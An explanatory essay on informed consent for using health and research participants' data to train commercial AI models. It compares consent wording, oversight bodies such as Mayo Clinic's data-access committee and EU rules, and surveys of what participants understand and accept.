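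The usual reason for requiring disclosure applies just as well to data. In its guidance on the revised rule, the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences explains that participants should know that their specimens can later contribute to commercial products, and whether they will benefit. *Negotiating Commercial Interests in Biospecimens* (2021) adds that disclosure could alert people to the commercial value of their tissue and give them a chance to negotiate. Someone who gives a blood sample and wears a watch for the same study may learn that the blood could make money but be told nothing about the heart recordings, even if the recordings are worth more to the company.

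An IRB could close the gap by deciding that a reasonable person would want to know about profit from data. Some universities already offer suitable wording. Rutgers' *AI in Human Subjects Research* (2025), a guide to writing consent forms, includes a sentence telling participants that an AI tool from the study may become part of a commercial product. Researchers then add either that they do not plan to share profits with participants or how they will share them.

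### Whether a clause must name the use

Consent clauses often cover things they don't name. Someone who agrees to "blood tests" agrees to some tests she has never heard of. *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* gives the example of a patient who consents to research on managing diabetes and may not foresee that her data could help train algorithms for unrelated conditions or commercial products. She would have less reason to be surprised by an algorithm that predicts her blood sugar. A general clause may therefore authorise some AI training without naming it, but arguably not uses that a reasonable person wouldn't expect from it.

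*Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) raises the problem that consent may be inadequate even when the form names AI training. Developers cannot predict exactly how a person's writing will affect a model's later output, so it is doubtful that the person's consent can be specific in the GDPR's sense. If so, adding a separate tick box for AI training would achieve little.

People can consent to research with uncertain results. The Common Rule calls for consent forms to say, where appropriate, that a treatment may involve risks that nobody can currently foresee, and a form could likewise say that a model's output is uncertain. A company can limit what it builds, so it has less excuse for being vague about its plans.

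### Brain recordings from several sources

Developers of brain foundation models use public archives of clinical and research recordings, and data that companies collect through headsets and implants. One archive, from Temple University Hospital, contains seizure recordings collected from more than 14,000 patients in the early 2000s. Emotiv, which specialises in consumer wellness and in measuring brain responses for marketing, has trained a foundation model on this archive and its own data. Hanley and colleagues use this case to show how data from very different settings end up in one model, but they do not accuse Emotiv of breaking the archive's terms.

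The terms participants agree to vary widely between datasets. Some prohibit re-identification or malicious use, some permit future research on health and disease, and some allow commercial use. When researchers share a dataset, they usually attach a data-use agreement, a contract that sets conditions for whoever receives the data. In principle, this agreement binds recipients to the participants' terms.

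Pooling data makes each dataset's terms much harder to apply. Hanley and colleagues imagine researchers publicly releasing a model trained on three kinds of data: epilepsy recordings from patients who consented to medical research, recordings from a meditation app that reserves broad rights of reuse, and data from a study of treatments for cognitive decline. A developer could apply separate rules to the three datasets if they were kept apart, but training on all of them produces a single set of parameters, and nobody can apply the epilepsy patients' terms to only their part of it.

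Hanley and colleagues propose applying the strictest terms to the whole pool as an interim default, especially where participants ruled out commercial use or limited research to therapy. The strictest terms can be hard to identify. If one dataset permits any research but no commercial use, and another permits commercial use but only for treatments, the developer would have to follow both limits and build only non-commercial treatment tools. A small dataset could then restrict a model trained mostly on other data, so companies would have a reason to leave it out. Doing so would respect its participants' wishes but might remove useful variety from the training data.

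For older datasets, Hanley and colleagues recommend that developers check the original consent terms and leave out any dataset collected without foundation models in mind, unless they have further authorisation or a "robust justification". The second exception could cover many datasets. For new datasets, they want consent forms to disclose that developers may train general-purpose models, reuse the data across fields and adapt the models for unknown purposes, possibly commercial and non-clinical. Participants who agreed would still be giving broad consent, but they would know much more about how broad it was.

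### Limits that disappear in a repository

Limits in a consent form are little use if the next user of the data never sees them. Jackson and Azmi (2025), in *Informed Consent Contexts in a Multidisciplinary Research Data Repository*, looked for consent terms in Borealis, a repository that serves nearly 70 Canadian universities and colleges. Of the 227 datasets they found with individual-level data about people, published between January 2022 and September 2024, only 45 included any information about consent. A developer who wanted to respect the participants' terms in the other 182 would have had to find and ask the original researchers.

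Jackson and Azmi could read the full consent wording for 39 datasets. For eight of these, the consent form told participants that other people would use the data for research. All eight were open to anyone, with no conditions beyond a Creative Commons licence, a standard public licence for sharing work. Two of the licences prohibited commercial use. The other six allowed it, so a company could train a product on those datasets without breaking the licence, even though participants had read only about research.

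Eight datasets are too few to estimate how often this happens, and repositories elsewhere may do better. But they show that limits can disappear without anyone deciding to override them, when a researcher chooses a standard licence. Jackson and Azmi recommend that repositories require depositors to attach the original consent terms and describe the limits in the dataset's metadata. A separate consent for AI training would also depend on such measures, because a participant's refusal protects her only if it stays with her record.

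### Three ways of asking

The simplest remedy is a separate tick box for model training, which starts empty and does not affect whether the person can join the study. Larrauri and colleagues propose that the accompanying text explain which data the company will use, what it will derive from them, what it wants to develop and what commercial arrangements it has made. The research team has to store each answer with the participant's record, check before each training run that the records of everyone who refused have been removed, and pass the answers to anyone who receives the data.

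A single checkbox still forces people to give one answer about very different models. Tiered consent would let a participant in a heart study allow the training of a heartbeat detector but refuse a general chatbot, or allow the study's sponsor to train models but not other companies. The team would prepare a separate set of records for each purpose. More choices mean more work and more chances of error, so a form with three or four clearly different options is probably more useful than one with twenty.

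With dynamic consent, participants can change their answers through a website or app, and researchers can ask them about uses not planned when the study began. The developer would check the current answers before each training run. If a participant changed her answer to "no" in June, the developer would leave her data out of a model trained in July, but a model trained on it in May would remain. San Diego State University's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Human Subjects Research Informed Consent Template* similarly promises to remove withdrawn participants' data from future AI processing only "to the extent possible".

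The case for dynamic consent rests more on its design than on evidence of how it works in practice. Larrauri and colleagues cite a survey of public preferences when they recommend it. *Guidance for Informed Consent in the Context of Artificial Intelligence* (Cambon-Thomsen, Chassang and colleagues, 2024) also favours it, based on a literature review, as long as participants get good information and access to the data is properly governed. A survey can show that people like the idea of changing their choices, but only records from running systems could show how many would still log in after a year, or whether those who answered a new request would differ from those who ignored it. The rheumatology clinic's experience with broad consent is a reason for caution. Only one of the 292 patients who signed later withdrew, and the others may have been content or may have forgotten about the form.

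### A vague clause and a specific one

The Rutgers guide contains both kinds of wording. One sentence is a notice that researchers may remove identifiers from participants' data and then reuse it in future studies without further consent. In others, researchers ask for permission to train an AI model, disclose possible commercial use and warn that participants typically cannot withdraw data after training. The two clauses below adapt the Rutgers and Kentucky wording to a company's study of heart health.

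| Vague clause | Specific clause |
|---|---|
| After removing your name and other identifiers, we may use your data for future research and product improvement without asking you again. | We are asking to use your heart recordings and survey answers, without your name, to train an AI model that detects irregular heartbeats. The company running this study may sell the model in watches or to hospitals, and you will not receive a share of the profits. It will not use your data to train chatbots or pass them to other companies. You can change your mind at any time, but we may not be able to remove your data's influence from a model we have already trained. You can say no and still join the study. ☐ Yes ☐ No |

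The participant learns from the vague clause that her data may be reused and that nobody will ask her again. She learns from the specific clause what the company wants to make and that it hopes to sell it. She also learns that she can refuse and stay in the study, so she can support the research without helping to build the product. If the company later changes its plans, she can hold it to the sentence about chatbots.

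The warning about withdrawal also makes more sense if participants have first been asked for permission to train AI on their data. In San Diego State's template, the paragraph on future use describes further studies and sharing with other researchers "to advance science and health". It then warns that it may be impossible to fully withdraw data from a trained AI system. Unless researchers add something more specific, a participant could first learn from that warning that her data might train a model.

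Asking for consent in advance is practical when researchers collect data directly from people, but much harder for an archive of twenty-year-old hospital recordings. *Biomedical data repositories require governance for artificial intelligence/machine learning applications* describes two projects that collect data directly, AI-READI and Voice. Both tell participants what data they will collect, store and use before asking for consent.

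### Length, fatigue and refusal

The specific clause is more than four times as long as the vague one, and people often skip explanations. In an experiment listed by the Social Science Research Council, some people playing a bargaining game could choose whether to let their decisions train an AI and whether to read how the training would work. Most agreed, but most chose not to read the explanation. People might take more care with medical records than with moves in a game, but the experiment shows that a separate opt-in doesn't guarantee an informed choice.

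The best approach is to put the main fact in the consent question itself. Someone who reads only "May we use your heart recordings to train an AI model that we may sell?" learns more than a vague consent clause would tell her. The details can follow for those who want them. *Public perceptions of health data sharing for artificial intelligence research*, based on focus groups in the UK, recommends letting participants choose how much detail they receive and offering a cooling-off period or a later chance to withdraw, which would help people who agreed too quickly.

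Repeated requests are harder to defend. Cambon-Thomsen and colleagues warn of "consent fatigue", in which people tick boxes without really understanding what they are agreeing to. A company that retrains its heartbeat detector every month should not ask participants for consent each time. It could ask once about that type of model and ask again only when it wants to build something different or give the data to another company, though it would have to decide honestly when a new model counts as different.

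Selective refusal could also make the model worse. In a study of 10,000 people, suppose 2,000 come from a community that distrusts medical research. If half of that community refuses AI training but a tenth of the other participants do, the community's share of the training data falls from 20% to about 12%. The model may then work less well for people in that community. Many brain datasets already underrepresent some groups. Hanley and colleagues cite a model for detecting Parkinson's disease from EEG that was 81% accurate for men and 64% for women, although the cause of that gap is unclear.

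An opt-out system would probably keep more of these people in the dataset, but some would be there only because they never saw the notice. Researchers who ask people to opt in can instead compare those who agreed with those who refused, give more weight to underrepresented groups, or recruit more people from them. These methods cost money and do not always work, so respecting people's refusals may still leave a developer with a less accurate model.

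## The view that oversight matters more than consent

Some ethicists and hospital leaders would not require consent for the use of de-identified data, in order to avoid the losses that refusals cause. In their view, protection comes from controlling who uses the data and for what purpose.

Supporters of this view point out that hardly anyone reads consent clauses. Crisis Text Line, a text-message counselling service, set out to share data with the company Loris.ai, and its terms of service could have permitted this. *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent* (2025) recounts that danah boyd, a former chair of the service's board, admitted she "knew darn straight that no one would read it". Reading more carefully might not help much. In an article by Kusterbeck, Matthew McCoy, a medical ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, calls informed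 consent to this sort of reuse "virtually impossible", because patients may not know about the sharing or be able to grasp every possible use.

They also argue that each person risks little and everyone benefits. A patient whose record helps train a diagnostic model has probably had treatments that researchers developed from other people's records. *Lung cancer screening with AI can discover cures for many early diseases* (2026) summarises a framework by Larson and colleagues, who regard sharing de-identified clinical data as a public good. Under this framework, anyone who uses the data becomes a steward, with a fiduciary duty (a duty to put someone else's interests first) to protect patients' privacy. Some scholars claim that people have a civic duty to share their health records, and that this duty overrides consent in certain contexts. Müller (2022), in *Is there a civic duty to support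 medical AI development*, objects that nobody had thoroughly challenged the usual arguments for such a duty in medical AI.

These arguments are not equally strong. People's failure to read consent clauses is a good reason to distrust terms of service, but a weaker reason to distrust a single plain question about AI training. The claim of low risk depends on whether de-identification works. Even if it does, people should be asked before their data is used, just as someone should ask before borrowing a bicycle even if they return it undamaged. The best argument is that a committee that approves each request can see who wants a participant's record five years after she signed, while she cannot. A review, *Ethical issues raised by artificial intelligence and big data in population health* (2025), notes that informed consent does not necessarily give people control over their data, and that control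 may be the more important question.

### Rules that already do without consent

US rules allow some research without consent. The Common Rule does not cover data that are not readily identifiable, and it exempts some secondary research on identifiable data. The exemptions apply, for example, if the data are public, if the researcher records them without identifiers and does not try to contact or re-identify anyone, or if the US health privacy law, HIPAA, already regulates the use. According to *Biomedical data repositories require governance for artificial intelligence/machine learning applications*, institutional review boards often disagree about whether a study needs consent and review.

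If a study isn't exempt, an IRB can still waive consent. Rahimzadeh, Jaffe and Spector-Bagdady, in *Data Procurement and Consent*, set out five conditions:

- The research involves no more than minimal risk.
- The researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver.
- If they want identifiable data, they could not practicably use data in another form.
- The waiver will not harm participants' rights and welfare.
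- Where appropriate, the researchers give participants more information afterwards.

Patients may get only a general notice about research when they register at a hospital, and may not understand that their data have trained an AI system. Rahimzadeh and colleagues encourage researchers to find better ways of telling them.

Supporters of this view want oversight in place of consent, but in the United States the Common Rule requires neither for data that are not readily identifiable. Institutions often add controls of their own. *The pediatric AI readiness framework* (2026) describes institutional review, data-use agreements and privacy law as the typical controls on de-identified data that developers use to build models. But a hospital that sets up a committee to vet companies can usually decide how strict the committee will be.

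European law keeps more of the oversight. Under the European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines, an organisation may presume that reusing data for scientific research is compatible with the purpose for which it first collected the data, so it can skip the test that normally applies to a change of purpose. The presumption also covers a hospital that passes records to a company for the company's own research. In one of the Board's examples, an institute that collected public social media posts to study a written dialect may reuse them to develop a spelling app for another research project without asking the people who wrote them.

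The reuse still needs a legal basis. A company may rely on legitimate interests, and may give scientific research "significant weight" when balancing its interests against people's rights, even if it hopes to profit. It must also consider what people would reasonably expect, and add safeguards if the remaining risk is too high. People have a right to object, though organisations can sometimes reject the objection. None of this helps a company whose work is not scientific research, so the developer of a general chatbot would gain little from it.

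Using health data requires a further legal exception, which the European Health Data Space can provide. This EU regulation, adopted in 2025, comes closest to what supporters of oversight want. Hospitals and many other holders of health data will have to make it available for listed purposes, which include training and testing algorithms for health care. A company will apply to a public body for a permit and analyse the data in a secure environment, from which it may download only non-personal results. It may not use the data for advertising or to set insurance premiums. Patients' consent is not required, but patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason. Opting out does not affect permits the body has already granted, and countries may override it for some important public purposes.

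Under the regulation as adopted, most rules on secondary use apply from 26 March 2029, but they apply to genetic data and data from clinical trials and research cohorts only from 26 March 2031. People who join a health study today will therefore wait more than four years for this system to cover most of the data they contribute, and nobody can yet say how well the permits or the opt-out will work.

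### Mayo Clinic and its patients' records

Mayo Clinic, a large non-profit hospital group in Minnesota, has shared data with companies for years. The data comes mostly from patients who came for treatment rather than from study volunteers. According to STAT's *Mayo sharing patient data with firms fuels AI innovation, concern over consent* (2020), Mayo agreed in 2016 to supply AliveCor, which makes portable heart monitors, with more than 2.8 million digital electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) collected over 20 years. AliveCor wanted to train AI to detect high blood potassium, which can be fatal. The partners also worked on detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. Mayo bought a stake in AliveCor the following year.

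In the two years before STAT's article, Mayo licensed de-identified patient data to 16 technology companies. Mayo would not name eight of them, because they had not agreed to disclosure. The others included the makers of a digital stethoscope and a wearable pregnancy monitor. The deals had earned Mayo less than $5 million, and its annual revenue was more than $13 billion. It could earn more from the deals as the companies grew. Mayo did not notify patients of the deals or ask for their consent. Andy Danielsen, chairman of Mayo's investment arm, told STAT that Mayo had a moral obligation to use the data, by itself and with companies, to advance medical care.

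By then Mayo was moving to tighter controls, which its executives call "data behind glass". Two of them described the system in interviews for the National Academy of Medicine's *Sharing Health Data* (2022). Mayo first made a de-identified copy of its records. It considered the data sufficiently de-identified if they could belong to any of ten people in the database. Its staff also removed identifying phrases, such as "this senator", from doctors' notes. An outside expert then certified that the risk of re-identification was low.

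A task force called One Table reviews requests for access and reports to Mayo's board of governors. If Mayo agrees, the company brings its algorithm into cloud storage that Google supplies and Mayo controls, and trains it there. Mayo can audit what the company does, and forbids it to combine the records with other data that would make re-identification more likely. The company can take away the trained algorithm or the finished analysis, but not the records. In 2020, however, Mayo told STAT that it might let a few Google employees see identifiable data where removing the identifiers was impractical.

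This description comes from Mayo's own executives, so it is better evidence of how they designed the system than of how well it works. They did not say how many requests One Table had refused, which would be a simple indication of how strict it is.

Mayo Clinic has de-identified about 28 of its roughly 100 petabytes of health records, according to MedCity News' *COO of Mayo Clinic Platform Believes De-identified Data Leads to Loss* (2026). In June 2026, Mayo and Microsoft announced that they were using Mayo's de-identified data to help develop a frontier model for health care, meaning one of the most capable of its kind. Mayo will own the model, and Microsoft plans to offer it to organisations worldwide through its cloud service. In the announcement, Mayo mentions patient trust and responsible stewardship but not consent.

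Patients can learn about such uses from Mayo Clinic's privacy notice, *Your Information. Your Rights. Our Responsibilities*, which states that Mayo may share de-identified information "to develop and improve AI tools and models". Mayo added information about AI models to the notice on 9 February 2026. Changes to the notice apply to all the information Mayo already has, including that of patients who last visited decades ago. The notice lists several things patients can opt out of, such as the hospital directory and fundraising messages, but sharing de-identified data for AI is not one of them.

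Patients in Minnesota have another choice. State law requires Mayo Clinic to ask their permission before using their medical records for research, according to Mayo's *Minnesota Research Authorization*. Mayo writes to them twice and may use the records if they do not reply. Its 2018 brochure about this permission mentions outside research partners but not companies or AI. Neither the brochure nor the privacy notice explains whether refusing would also keep a patient's record out of the de-identified data that companies can use.

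Mayo could let patients opt out of having their de-identified information disclosed to third parties for future research. Foundation Medicine, a company that analyses the genetics of tumours, already does this, though patients can't opt out of datasets it has already made. According to STAT, Mayo was considering a similar opt-out in 2020, along with more specific disclosures. The 2026 notice contains more disclosure but no such opt-out.

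The objections to Mayo's deals go beyond privacy. Spector-Bagdady, a bioethicist and lawyer at the University of Michigan, told STAT that it is disrespectful to use people's data without permission or to profit from it without giving something back. Tighter security would not resolve this objection, which applies even if nobody re-identifies any records. Her university had decided that the consent form patients usually sign, which covers reuse for medical research, did not justify commercial use of their data, even in de-identified form. It therefore refused to supply companies with old records in bulk, which excluded many years of data from such deals.

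### What each form of oversight can stop

Mayo combines several kinds of oversight that protect against different risks. The table compares the protection each provides before a company trains a model and after the model has left the data holder's control.

| Form of oversight | Before training | After the model has left |
|---|---|---|
| Access committee | Can refuse the company or the purpose | Can refuse further data, but has no direct control of the model |
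| Secure environment | Stops the company copying records | Keeps the records in place, but does not limit the model's use |
| Contract | Sets the permitted uses | Can limit the model's use, if someone checks and enforces it |
| Benefit sharing | Does not stop any use | Can return money, access or lower prices to patients |
| Panel of affected people | Can advise, or refuse if it has the power | Can object to new uses, if someone tells it about them |

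A secure environment is the most concrete of these protections. Nobody can recall a dataset once others have copied it, and a secure environment addresses that problem better than consent forms do. But a company that has trained a model no longer needs the records. In an example from Hanley and colleagues, a surveillance company adapted a university team's brain model to monitor employees. The company could still have downloaded that model even if the team had trained it in a secure environment. *From Data Stewardship to Model Stewardship* (2026) argues that training is a fundamentally new form of data use, and that oversight must therefore extend to the model.

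A hospital's contract could require a company to use a heartbeat detector only in health care and to impose the same limit on anyone who buys the detector. But patients are not usually parties to such a contract and may never see it. Mayo declined to give STAT copies of its agreements, citing confidentiality clauses, so outsiders could not check what the companies had promised.

Benefit sharing addresses exploitation rather than misuse. McCoy argues in Kusterbeck's article that patient communities should share in the benefits when companies use their data, since those communities also bear the risks. Mayo's executives told STAT that compensating patients could slow innovation. That is a weaker objection to returning benefits to communities, the approach Hanley and colleagues prefer.

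Panels vary most in what they can do. Mayo created an advisory board in 2021. When the National Academy of Medicine described it, the board had 11 members, all patients living near Mayo's headquarters in Rochester. Members give opinions on how AI and data sharing could affect patients and the community, but the Academy does not mention any power to block a deal. Larrauri and colleagues want patients both to lead the governance of their data and to give separate consent for training, so it is possible to demand oversight without opposing consent.

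In *From Clicks to Consensus*, Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) propose letting a panel give or refuse consent on everyone's behalf. A regulator or company would ask for a "consent assembly" on a particular purpose. The organisers would choose members at random but make sure the group resembled the wider population. Members would hear from companies and independent experts, discuss the proposal, then accept it, accept it with conditions or reject it. The organisers would pass on only recommendations that at least 75% of members supported, and a regulator or company that did not follow them would have to explain why.

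The assemblies in the proposal are imaginary. Kyi and colleagues wrote two scenarios and asked an expert on citizens' panels to check that they were realistic. In one, online platforms want to sell users' photos to a start-up training a generative model. The users had agreed to "sharing data with third parties", but the assembly refuses because they could not have foreseen this technology. Kyi and colleagues wrote that outcome themselves, so it is not evidence of what a real assembly would decide.

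There is better evidence that ordinary people can reach agreement in this way. Kyi and colleagues cite a study of real citizens' panels on public policy, in which three-quarters of the proposals had the support of more than 90% of members. Even if a panel agreed, the minority outside it who disliked its decision would still be bound by it. Kyi and colleagues suggest separate assemblies for groups with particular concerns, which would help a community that distrusts medical research, but not a single patient who wants to say no.

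### Who chooses the overseers

The main objection to this view is that a data holder that chooses its own overseers may get oversight that suits it. Mayo decides who sits on One Table, which reports to Mayo's board, and Mayo has owned shares in at least one company that received its data. Even committee members acting in good faith have a reason to favor a deal that their employer will gain from. STAT also reported on Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital that gave a company called Paige.AI access to 25 million pathology slides. The hospital and several of its clinicians and board members held shares in the company.

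Defenders of oversight can reply that hospitals have a lot to lose from a scandal, which could cost Mayo far more than the $5 million it had earned from its data deals. But bad publicity only deters a hospital if the public can find out what it did, and Mayo kept the names of half its partners secret.

A better reply is that consent involves the same conflict of interest, because the organisation that wants the data also writes the form and can choose a phrase as vague as "product improvement". But a participant who is asked can refuse, and the organisation cannot reason away her refusal, whereas a committee might persuade itself to approve a deal.

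The strongest reply is to have someone other than the data holder choose the overseers. Under the European Health Data Space, a public body will decide on permits. An independent trustee, which the European Data Protection Board suggests for broad consent, could also make such decisions instead of the data holder. For lung scans, *Lung cancer screening with AI can discover cures for many early diseases* proposes a public utility that could legally require clinics to give it access to their images, which would stay at the clinics.

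Independent overseers still work under rules that companies try to influence. In its June response to the Board's draft, the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2026), a think tank partly funded by a law firm and more than 80 companies, welcomed the use of legitimate interests for commercial research. It also asked the Board to drop society's "wellbeing" from the test of what counts as scientific research, and to explain how companies can meet the requirements for independence and outside checking when their research follows a product plan. It has a point, since the GDPR's explanatory text counts privately funded research and technological development as research. But a looser test means more product development can benefit from rules that don't require consent, even though those rules are justified partly by the independence and openness of science.

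The University of Michigan uses both oversight and consent. According to Michigan Medicine's *As Hospitals Walk Tightrope of Patient Data Sharing*, a committee must review, approve and track every project that shares patients' data or samples with companies. The university also asks patients for separate permission to share their data with companies, and they can withdraw it later to stop further sharing. If someone refuses, the university marks their record as off-limits to industry, though its own researchers may still use it under a broader consent and with ethics approval. The committee can therefore reject a bad project even if thousands of people agreed without reading the form, but it cannot give companies the record of someone who refused, even for a project it thinks is good.

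## What participants understand and expect

The three views differ partly on two factual questions: whether people who accept a broad clause know that it can cover training a commercial AI model, and whether they would still accept it if they knew. Nobody seems to have put both questions to the same group of participants. Existing studies measure whether people are willing to share their data, whether they understand the terms, and whether they want to be asked. These are easy to confuse. For example, someone may be willing to give blood, object to a nurse taking it without asking, and not know what the laboratory will do with it.

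### What people say when they can explain themselves

*Public perceptions of health data sharing for artificial intelligence research* reports on eight online focus groups that researchers at Oxford held with 41 UK adults between May and July 2024. The groups discussed three situations. In the first, a university wanted limited, specified data for a cancer study. In the second, a research database wanted much broader data from a patient seeing a doctor about mental health. In the third, a parent had to decide whether to share a child's data, which would go abroad and involve a company. Participants were most comfortable with the first and most cautious about the third. The third situation differed from the others in several ways, so it is unclear how much of the caution was about the company.

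Some participants suspected that a company would collect data for a good cause and then use it in its other businesses. But many thought companies had the money to get the research done, and one said, "I don't have concerns about companies making money as long as patients benefit." According to NDORMS, the Oxford department that ran the study, another participant said that with her "person-hat" on she had reservations about giving companies her data, but with her "patient-hat" on she would share it with almost anyone who could speed up treatment for her condition. Training an irregular-heartbeat detector could help patients in this way, but the case for training a general chatbot would be much weaker.

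Support for broad consent also became more conditional when people had time to discuss it. *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* (van Gils-Schmidt, Hinrichsen and colleagues, 2025) reports telephone interviews with 13 members and nine representatives of German patient organisations. Twelve of the 22 spoke favourably about broad consent, mostly because they wanted to help research, but most interviewees did not want to agree without knowing the purpose or outcome of the research, and many wanted a shorter time limit.

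Interviewees' positive comments were often about sharing data in general, while their critical comments were about broad consent itself. A yes-or-no survey could therefore record support for medical research as support for a particular form of consent.

One representative suggested renewing broad consent every five years. Van Gils-Schmidt and colleagues propose "dynamic broad consent", in which researchers would not need new consent for each study, but participants could use an app to read about planned and finished studies and withdraw from any or all of them.

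### Whether mentioning AI changes the answer

The most direct evidence about model training comes from *Understanding People’s Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, by Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg. They recruited people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and analysed answers from 157 of them. Each person read 12 short descriptions of studies in which participants would talk to a chatbot, and said whether they would take part.

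The descriptions varied in seven ways: the topic, who ran the chatbot, how far the researchers would anonymise the data, how long they would keep it, whether it would be used to improve the model, who else could use it, and whether the researchers would contact participants about later uses. Alzughbi and colleagues changed these features in different combinations so that they could estimate the effect of each one.

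Overall, people were willing to join 61.4% of the studies described to them, and anonymisation affected their willingness most. Willingness was over 80% when the description promised full anonymity, about 60% when parts of the conversation might still reveal their identity, and about 40% when the researchers would link the conversation to their name and email address.

People were slightly more willing to take part in a study if the chatbot would use their data to tailor its answers to them than if it would not learn from the data at all. Training to improve the chatbot's general accuracy, which is closer to what a company does when it builds a product for everyone, had no clear effect on willingness, but people rated studies with this kind of training as more useful and more appropriate than studies without it.

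The favourable responses reported by Alzughbi and colleagues challenge the assumption that participants would refuse if they knew about AI training. However, the study's descriptions presented training as an improvement and did not mention that a model might memorise and reveal what someone had said. The researchers acknowledge that this wording may have made people more favourable. About 90% of participants had used ChatGPT, so many could expect to benefit from a better chatbot. By contrast, someone whose heart recordings help train a hospital's diagnostic system may never use it.

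Full anonymity is also hard to guarantee when people write freely about their lives. Participants were more willing to let outside researchers and industry partners reuse their data if it was fully anonymised than if it was only partly anonymised. Their response to partial anonymisation is probably the better guide to Anthropic's interviews, since the company's notices allow it to link answers to account information.

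*Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 103 patients of a New York health system about software that listens to an appointment and drafts the doctor's notes. After a brief explanation, 84 patients (81.6%) agreed to its use, but 57 (55.3%) agreed when a longer explanation disclosed the AI features, data storage and corporate involvement. Sixty-one patients (59.2%) did not want their data shared with the company that supplied the software.

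The drop shows that agreement to a short description can depend on what the description leaves out. It doesn't show which of the added facts mattered, and a longer explanation may make people suspicious whatever it contains. The patients were also deciding about a recording of a private appointment, not about joining a study. A better test for broad consent would randomly give half the participants a form with a sentence about commercial AI training and the other half the same form without it. Researchers could then compare how many in each group signed and ask everyone what they thought they had agreed to.

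### Companies and other recipients

People's answers change more consistently when a question mentions companies. In *The use of personal health information outside the circle of care*, Tosoni, Voruganti and colleagues (2021) surveyed cancer patients in the waiting rooms of a Toronto hospital in 2019 and analysed responses from 222 of them. Among those who answered the question about consent, 56% preferred broad consent, 38% preferred study-specific consent and 6% would not share their health information. But 51% were uncomfortable sharing it with for-profit businesses, and 27% were comfortable.

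Both results come from the same patients, of whom 119 preferred broad consent and 59 were comfortable sharing data with businesses. Even if all 59 were among the 119, the remaining 60, just over half of those who preferred broad consent, had not said they were comfortable sharing with businesses.

Far fewer patients were uncomfortable when the company was working with the hospital on a research project (28%) than when the hospital was not directly involved (51%). Patients may trust the hospital to oversee its partner. If so, their answers give little support to a company that runs its own study, or to a hospital that hands over records and takes no further part.

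Surveys in other countries show a similar preference for doctors and public researchers. Niño de Rivera, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 610 US adults online in March 2023 about sharing anonymous research data (*Integrating public preferences to overcome racial disparities in research*). Richter, Borzikowsky and colleagues (2020) report an online survey of 7,430 Dutch patients and a telephone survey of 1,006 people representing the German public (*Secondary research use of personal medical data*).

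| Survey | Doctors, hospitals or public research | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Toronto patients, Tosoni and colleagues | 83% comfortable sharing with their own hospital's researchers | 27% comfortable with for-profit businesses |
| US adults, Niño de Rivera and colleagues | 77% would share mental health data with doctors and nurses | 40% would share it with health-technology companies |
| German adults who approved of donating data, Richter and colleagues | 96.7% would allow universities and public institutes to use it | 16.6% would allow industry to use it |
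| Dutch patients, Richter and colleagues | 92.3% of a subgroup would give broad consent after reading the form | 28.8% would permit commercial uses such as making medicines or apps |

The similar results in the last two rows come from different questions. Germans chose acceptable recipients from a list. Dutch patients could answer that it depended on the institution or purpose, and 42.3% did, while only 8.4% refused commercial use outright. Many people who do not tick "industry" on a list might accept a particular company making a particular medicine. None of these questions about companies mentioned training an AI model, so the answers are evidence about commercial use only.

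### What people understand after reading the form

For the Dutch survey, Richter and colleagues offered patients an information brochure and a hypothetical broad consent form, closely based on documents from a German hospital. They tested the 5,258 who chose to read them. Only 54.1% understood the scientific scope of the permitted uses, and 59.0% understood that outside researchers might use the data. In an earlier test of 254 German patients, the figures were 46.1% and 31.9%.

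Each of these questions consisted of two contradictory statements. Richter and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if a patient agreed with the false statement or with neither, so some errors may come from unsure patients who left both blank. Some correct answers were probably lucky guesses. The Dutch patients did better on other points, with 76.8% knowing they could withdraw and 84.5% understanding that data protection is never absolute. Two of the three questions they found hardest were about who might use the data and for what. People need to understand both to recognise that a clause could cover a company's AI model.

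People who have actually consented to a biobank also forget important terms. *Research participants’ perceptions and views on consent for biobank research*, a review, describes a US biobank that randomly assigned patients to one of three types of consent. Later, 25% did not recall signing a form, and 54% could not correctly say who they had allowed the biobank to share their data with. In a Swedish biobank, only 31.6% knew they could withdraw. *Health care users’ acceptance of broad consent for storage of biological materials* reports high acceptance of broad consent in Uganda, but almost half the participants believed that laboratories destroyed their samples immediately after testing.

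High acceptance of data sharing is poor evidence that people understand it, but understanding more would not necessarily make them refuse. *Ethical, Legal, and Social Issues Related to the Inclusion of Individuals*, a review of research on health records, notes that researchers have not shown a link between sharing data and how well people understand or remember the consent process.

Making the consent form longer may not help. *How about me giving blood for the COVID vaccine* reports interviews with participants in long-running dengue studies in Nicaragua and Colombia. They did not understand from a university's standard form that nobody would tell them about future uses or users of their data, a point the official US broad consent form must cover. They wanted more information, but those who received a fuller version found it too long, and a few began to worry about why the researchers were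 explaining so much.

These tests do not cover AI training, and people's general knowledge of it is patchy. *Patient Perceptions on Data Sharing and Applying Artificial Intelligence to Health Care* (Aggarwal, Farag and colleagues, 2021) reports that 408 patients surveyed at a UK teaching hospital generally had little prior knowledge. Alzughbi and colleagues asked their participants what happens to the data people enter into chatbots, and 47.8% answered that it trains future models, while 22.3% did not know. Participants apparently gave only one answer, so some who chose "commercial purposes" may also have known about training. Still, most of these participants used chatbots, and patients are unlikely to be better at recognising that "product improvement" can mean AI training when the form doesn't mention AI.

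### Wanting to be asked

People willing to share their data may still want a say in how it is used. Of patients surveyed in Toronto, 63% wanted the hospital to ask permission before adding them to a list that researchers could search for possible participants, and 61% wanted to be able to track who was using their information and why. Patients under 50 preferred study-specific consent to broad consent by 50% to 42%, while those aged 75 or over preferred broad consent by 72% to 24%. Tosoni and colleagues see this as a generational shift, but one survey cannot show whether preferences differ between generations or change as people age.

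Being asked once may be enough for many people. In a survey of the public, *Dynamic consent, communication and return of results in large-scale health data reuse*, 69.8% preferred agreeing to a broad range of research questions, and 30.2% preferred to know the specific question first. About a third did not care how often researchers sought their consent. This is some of the clearest support for broad consent, but it applies to research questions, which would hardly include building a chatbot to sell.

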